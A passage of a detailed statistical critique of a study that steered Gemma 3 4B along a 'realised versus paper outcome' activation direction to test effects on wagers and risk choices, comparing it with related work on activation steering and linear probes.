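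Imas and later researchers found that people take more risk after paper outcomes and less after realised ones. The models' answers also depended on the condition, but they did not follow this pattern.

| Earlier outcome | People | Models' wagers | Models' risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper loss | more risk | higher after large losses, lower after small ones | higher after large losses |
| Paper gain | more risk | lower | higher after small and large gains |
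| Realised loss | less risk | higher | higher after large and extreme losses |

After paper gains, the models bet less money but chose riskier machines, so the two measures of risk don't even agree with each other.

The realisation effect concerns the difference between a paper loss and a realised loss of the same size, which these results don't compare. Walsh and Barkett compared each paper condition with breaking even on paper, and each realised condition with a small realised loss. Suppose the average wager is 100 francs after breaking even on paper and 110 after a large paper loss, but 50 after a small realised loss and 60 after a large one. Both large losses raise the wager by 10 francs, yet the models bet far less after the realised loss than after the paper one, as people do. The same increases could also occur if the models bet more after the realised loss. The reported averages also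 pool all 25 models, so they are weak evidence about Gemma.

### Projections and bets

Gemma's wagers were higher for prompts with higher projections onto the direction, by 84 francs per standard deviation. But the prompts also differed in topic, amount, author and whether they described a gain or a loss. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for these differences, and for whether a prompt was the settled or the open member of its pair, the figure fell to 5 francs (p = 0.78). They conclude that the association came from the structure of the prompts.

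This conclusion fits the wagers better than the risk levels. Adding the controls barely changed the association for risk levels, from 0.136 to 0.134 points per standard deviation, but made it less certain (p rose from 0.021 to 0.053). If the association is real, it is the opposite of the human pattern, because prompts that looked more settled were associated with slightly higher risk levels.

The correlation of 0.07 reported earlier, between within-pair differences in projection and in wager, has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.18 with 324 pairs. Differences in projection therefore explain at most about 3% of the variation in wager differences.

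Both analyses could miss an effect of outcome status. Suppose Gemma bet about 50 francs less on the settled prompt in every pair, however far apart the two projections were. The correlation within pairs would be close to zero, because pairs with a larger projection gap would not have a larger betting gap. The regression coefficient could also be zero, because controlling for the prompt's role in its pair removes the average difference between settled and open prompts. The analyses show that the strength of the projection doesn't predict Gemma's bets, but not whether Gemma bets differently on settled and open prompts.

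### Bets with steering

Walsh and Barkett then added the direction to layer 18 at the last token while Gemma answered 648 behaviour prompts. Positive pushes are towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open". The table shows the average change relative to Gemma's unsteered answers on the same prompts.

| Push | Prompts compared | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
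| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every row for both measures, but the small average changes are better evidence that steering had little effect. If 40% of wagers rose by 100 francs and the rest stayed the same, the median change would still be zero, even though the average would rise by 40 francs.

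Wagers rose slightly with steering in either direction. All five rows use the same unsteered answers for comparison, so if those answers happened to be low, every row would show an increase. Any disturbance might also raise wagers on average if most unsteered wagers are near the bottom of the scale, where they have more room to rise than to fall. Comparing the steered runs with each other avoids the shared baseline. The average wager was 4.6 francs lower at +50 than at −50, and the average risk level was 0.08 lower, although the two runs don't cover exactly the same prompts.

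The risk levels fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, by 0.17 points. This matches the direction of the human effect, with less risk as outcomes look more settled. However, 0.17 points is small on a five-point scale, and the trend could be noise, since the paper gives no confidence intervals. Among answers that contained exactly two whole numbers, the increase at −50 was only 0.057.

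Each comparison excluded about a quarter of the prompts because Gemma didn't give a usable answer with steering, without it, or both. With a push of −50, 34% of all answers didn't contain exactly two whole numbers, including 49% for Sonnet's prompts, 32% for Grok's and 21% for GPT-5.4's. Most of these failures probably come from the prompts themselves, because tripling the push from 50 to 150 reduced the number of usable prompts only from 476 to 473. Walsh and Barkett suggest instead that steering disturbs the format of the answers, but such a small drop also suggests that none of the pushes came close to disrupting the model.

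### Labelling outcomes as realised or paper

As a check on the method, Walsh and Barkett also steered Gemma on the labelling task described earlier, with the answers "REALIZED" and "PAPER". They compared the probabilities of the two labels directly, which avoids badly formatted answers. The paper's overall figures imply these rates at each push:

| Push | "REALIZED" for settled prompts | "REALIZED" for open prompts |
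|---|---|---|
| −100 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 16% | 12% |
| +100 | 21% | 18% |

Averaged over the three runs, Gemma answered "REALIZED" for 16.9% of settled prompts and 13.7% of open ones. Its labels barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt, whereas the direction ordered 81% of the same pairs correctly. Ordering a pair is easier than classifying a single prompt, so these results aren't directly comparable. By the same calculation as for the validation prompts, a single threshold on the projections would classify about 61% to 73% of these prompts correctly, compared with 52% for Gemma's unsteered labels. A fairer comparison would order each pair by how strongly Gemma favours "REALIZED", which would cancel its general preference for "PAPER".

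Steering did change the labels, with "REALIZED" answers rising from about 78 of the 648 prompts at −100 to about 128 at +100. At most 206 prompts can have changed label between these runs, so a net change of 50 is at least 3.5 standard errors from zero if the prompts are independent. Related prompts make this less certain, but the change is still reasonable evidence that the code worked and that steering by 100 could affect an answer.

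The higher rate of "REALIZED" answers is poor evidence that the push changed what Gemma's activations encode about the outcome. The rate rose by about as much for open prompts as for settled ones, so the push might only have made that word more likely. Opposite pushes having opposite effects doesn't rule this out, because a small push along almost any direction will raise the probability of one label, and reversing it will lower that probability. Only a comparison with random directions would show whether the effect is unusual. Besides the doubled instructions mentioned earlier, the test was also flawed because its direction came from all the pairs, including the behaviour pairs, instead of from the training pairs alone.

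### How large the pushes were

A push of 150 could be slightly larger than the natural difference between settled and open prompts or more than 20 times as large, depending on how Walsh and Barkett calculated their projections. If they used a direction of length one, the average gap on the training pairs is the length of w, the difference of means. If they used w itself, the gap is the square of that length. The training gap is 417, so w has a length of either 417 or √417 = 20.4. The method doesn't affect the ratios between gaps, but it does affect how a push compares with a gap. The steering code adds a normalised direction, so a push of 150 presumably has a length of 150. On the behaviour prompts, the reported gap of 137 is a distance of 137 in the first case and 137/20.4 = 6.7 in the second.

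| Push | Multiple of the natural gap if w has length 417 | Multiple of the natural gap if w has length 20.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 15 |
| 150 | 1.09 | 22 |

A length of 417 is more likely. The paper states that the projections and the steering used the same direction, which it describes as normalised. The size of Gemma's activations also supports this length. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the average activation in a 46-layer Gemma model had a length of 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31. If activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B are in this range, a difference of 417 is 2% to 13% of their length, and one of 20 is at most 0.6%. The concept directions that Wu and colleagues computed in Qwen3 models were 12% to 27% as long as the activations, but a contrast between two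 nearly identical prompts should be smaller than that, so this argument isn't decisive.

If the length is 417, a push of 150 moves the average open behaviour prompt just past the average settled one. Steering should then reproduce whatever part of the natural betting difference depends on this component at the last token. If Gemma naturally bets 5 francs less on settled prompts, steering should lower bets by at most 5 francs, which the study could not have detected. If the length is 20.4, even the weakest push went far beyond the natural range, and the null result is much stronger evidence that Gemma doesn't use the direction at this point.

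The pushes were small compared with those in other steering studies. A push of 150 is about 1% to 5% of the activation's length, if activation lengths are similar to those in the 46-layer model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also steered at the last token and needed pushes of 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model, compared with 8 to 14 in a Llama model. Gemma's larger activations are a more likely reason for this gap than the paper's main explanation, which is that the two models' feature vectors are scaled differently. The paper's formula divides by the length of each vector, which should remove any difference in scaling.

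The same push can also be larger relative to the activation for some prompts than for others. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that the length of the last token's activation varies much more between prompts in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama or Qwen models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by making each push a fixed fraction of the length of the activation it changes.

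### Whether the missing reversal rules out a weak push

Walsh and Barkett argue that the weakness of the pushes alone doesn't explain the result, because even a weak negative push should have moved bets in the opposite direction from a positive one, and it didn't. This argument holds only if the study could have detected a small reversal. Suppose the changes in individual wagers had a standard deviation of 150 francs. With 478 prompts, the average change would have a standard error of about 7 francs, so true effects of +3 and −3 francs could easily both appear as increases.

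Recording only one answer per prompt makes small effects even harder to see, because a push can make a wager of 100 francs less likely while leaving it the most likely answer. Calculating the average wager from the probabilities of all possible answers would be more sensitive.

Steering can also have very little effect over part of its range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probability of a concept appearing in a model's output follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, and finds roughly this shape for concepts such as joy. Suppose a risky answer has a probability of 1.8%, which is a log-odds of −4. Steering that changes the log-odds by 0.5 would raise the probability to 2.9% or lower it to 1.1%, depending on its direction. A sample of 478 answers would be too small to show this reversal reliably.

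The only negative push in the betting experiment was −50, which is about a third of the natural gap if the direction has a length of 417. A proper test of symmetry would also need pushes of −75, −100 and −150, with separate results for settled and open prompts, because pushing an already settled prompt further towards "settled" may do nothing. The risk levels in the steering table moved in opposite directions at −50 and +150, so the claim that nothing reversed is true only of the wagers.

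### Layer and token

Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and one token, so Gemma could still use the original information from other tokens. The words describing the outcome come earlier in the prompt, and steering didn't change their activations. Attention blocks in the 16 layers after layer 18 could still copy that information to the last token. Steering all the tokens would prevent most of this copying.

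Layer 18 may also be too early for steering. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the best steering layer in every Qwen3 model was about 80% of the way through, which would be layer 27 in Gemma 3 4B. Walsh and Barkett's proposed follow-up covers only layers 14 to 22, so it would not test layer 27. However, layer 18 is within the range of best steering layers in the emotion study described earlier. These results justify testing a wider range of layers, but they don't show that layer 18 was a bad choice.

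The direction may also be wrong. Settlement may shift activations differently in prompts that ask for a bet, or the direction may detect wording instead of settlement. In either case, a push of the right size could still fail to change the information that Gemma uses.

### Default answers

Walsh and Barkett think the most plausible explanation is that the direction reflects what the prompt means but has little connection to how Gemma picks a number. The amounts mentioned in the prompt, or habits from training such as a preference for round numbers, may matter far more. This would explain why the medians were zero and why the link between projection and wager disappeared after controlling for amount and topic. But a push that was too weak would also produce both results.

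The existing data could test this explanation. If Gemma follows defaults, it should often give the same wager for both prompts in a pair, and its wagers should depend strongly on the amount in the prompt. If a high share of the wagers are identical, that would also explain why steering did not change risk choices, even if the method works. The 25-model results don't help much. They show that framing can affect answers, so models don't always follow defaults, but Gemma may behave differently from the average model.

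### Entanglement with other computation

A direction can also be hard to use because it overlaps with directions the model needs for other purposes. Liu (2026) makes this argument about medical exam questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu studied errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on questions it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

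Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, on a test set of 1,273 questions. None of the targeted versions reliably improved accuracy, although steering still changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. Steering with the same code also changed refusals as expected. Walsh and Barkett have no equivalent test for their betting experiment.

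Removing the outcome-status direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by an average of 0.3 points. By Liu's measure, 88% of the direction is shared with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation that produces answers, so pushing along it does as much harm as good. Liu acknowledges that the direction might instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, which would also explain the drop in accuracy. The comparison with random directions is rather weak, because the effect of removing the outcome-status direction was only about two standard deviations (1.8 points each) from the random average, and ten random directions are too few to estimate how often chance would produce such a result.

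A small neural network that learned how to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This suggests that part of the problem was changing the activations in the same way for every question. Linear probes were still useful without steering. A probe for correct answers had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the test set, but keeping the 60% of answers it scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

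Entanglement explains the outcome-status result less well. If it were the cause, steering should change many answers, often for the worse, but Gemma's median bet didn't change, and its answers were no more likely to be unusable at +150 than at +50. But Liu's pushes were about 17% of the activation's length, so larger pushes in Gemma might reveal the same problem.

### Detecting a property and predicting a choice

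The outcome-status direction detects something in the prompt. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that a direction that predicts what the model is about to do may be different. They studied six behaviours, such as refusing a request or preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, in four models that write out their reasoning before answering.

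At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they had the model finish its response ten times and counted how often the behaviour appeared. A linear probe trained on activations from these points was 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not. An otherwise identical probe, trained only on activations from final answers, was much worse at predicting the behaviour during the reasoning. The two probes did about equally well on final answers, where the behaviour was already present in the text.

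Kortukov and colleagues used a nonlinear version of the first probe to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several possible next sentences, and the program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B preferred the immediate reward 46% of the time without this control, 89% when the program kept the sentences with the highest predicted chance, and 5% when it kept those with the lowest.

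This method changes the text without editing the activations, so it would work even if the model didn't use the information the probe reads. It therefore doesn't show that adding a prediction direction would be effective. The usual difference-of-means directions, computed from final answers, also steered several of the behaviours well, so a direction that detects a behaviour can sometimes steer it too.

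One could compute a prediction direction for Gemma by comparing prompts that led to high bets with prompts that led to low ones, matched for topic and amount. If adding that direction changed bets, one could then measure its cosine similarity to the outcome-status direction. A value near zero would support Walsh and Barkett's view that the status signal isn't connected to the choice of a number.

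### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A probe can sometimes recover an answer that the model fails to give. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), eight models read short stories that contradicted common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In every model, linear probes recovered the answer the story supported for at least 97% of 80 questions. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

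Qwen2.5-7B identified the right causal direction 99% of the time when it chose between two lettered options, compared with 26% when it answered an ordinary yes-or-no question. The information was available to the model, but it didn't use it in the yes-or-no format.

Ding and Zhang changed the activation's projection onto a single direction for the answer and found no detectable effect on the yes-or-no answers, which they describe as a null result with limited statistical power. Copying the whole activation from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But they copied it at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the activation may contain little more than the other question's answer. When they left two related families of questions out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, although the model answered all of those questions correctly. The probe had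 partly learned the form of the questions, so its 97% accuracy probably overstates what the models had computed.

Gemma may have done poorly with the labels "REALIZED" and "PAPER" because of a similar problem with format. The labels are investors' jargon, and "paper" has a much more common meaning. A fairer test of whether Gemma can report outcome status would ask "Can this loss still change?" with lettered options, and switch the letters between prompts. If Gemma usually answered correctly, the information would be available for at least one kind of answer, but we would still need to explain why it doesn't affect bets. Having Gemma choose between a safe bet and a risky one would also avoid the difficulties of measuring risk with freely chosen numbers.

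### Directions that do change risk choices

Other directions can change risk choices in Gemma models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) computed a steering vector from Gemma-2-9B's own choices. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars, and the gamble it chose faced a new random one in the next round. Over 3,000 rounds, gambles that the model chose more often lasted longer, which gave an estimate of its preference for each kind. The steering vector consisted of the weights from a regression that predicted this estimate from the model's activations.

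Adding this vector made Gemma choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A second vector, fitted to the amounts Gemma would pay for each gamble, had the same effects. A third vector, taken from the difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "guarantee", had little effect on the choices. Walsh and Barkett's direction resembles the third vector because both come from what the text describes rather than what the model chooses.

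The comparison has limits. Zhu and colleagues used pushes of up to 900 at every token, and the two fitted vectors and the word vector worked best at layers 39 to 41, close to the output. They tested only four gambles and used those same gambles to choose the best layers. In their example prompt, the risky gamble is option A. If that order never changed, a vector that favoured the letter "A" would appear to increase risk-taking. However, the fitted vectors also changed how risky Gemma rated activities such as bungee jumping, which a preference for "A" can't explain.

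Two other projects suggest that the Gemma 3 family can also be steered. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* examined Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning on a small set of multiple-choice questions made it risk-seeking or risk-averse, and found that most of the change amounted to adding a steering vector. The project page *Detection Is Not Enough* reports that changing a small set of neurons in Gemma 3 4B itself raised a benchmark score by 4.5 percentage points, while changing random neurons had no effect. It also reports that features good for detection are not reliably good steering targets.

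A useful positive control for Walsh and Barkett's experiment would be a vector fitted to Gemma 3 4B's own choices, added at layer 18 and the last token with the same pushes and 648 prompts. If bets still didn't change, the likely cause would be the layer, the token, the size of the push or the way the prompts measure risk. If bets did change, the outcome-status direction would be the more likely reason they didn't change in the original experiment. The average difference in bets between settled and open prompts would then show whether outcome status affects bets at all.
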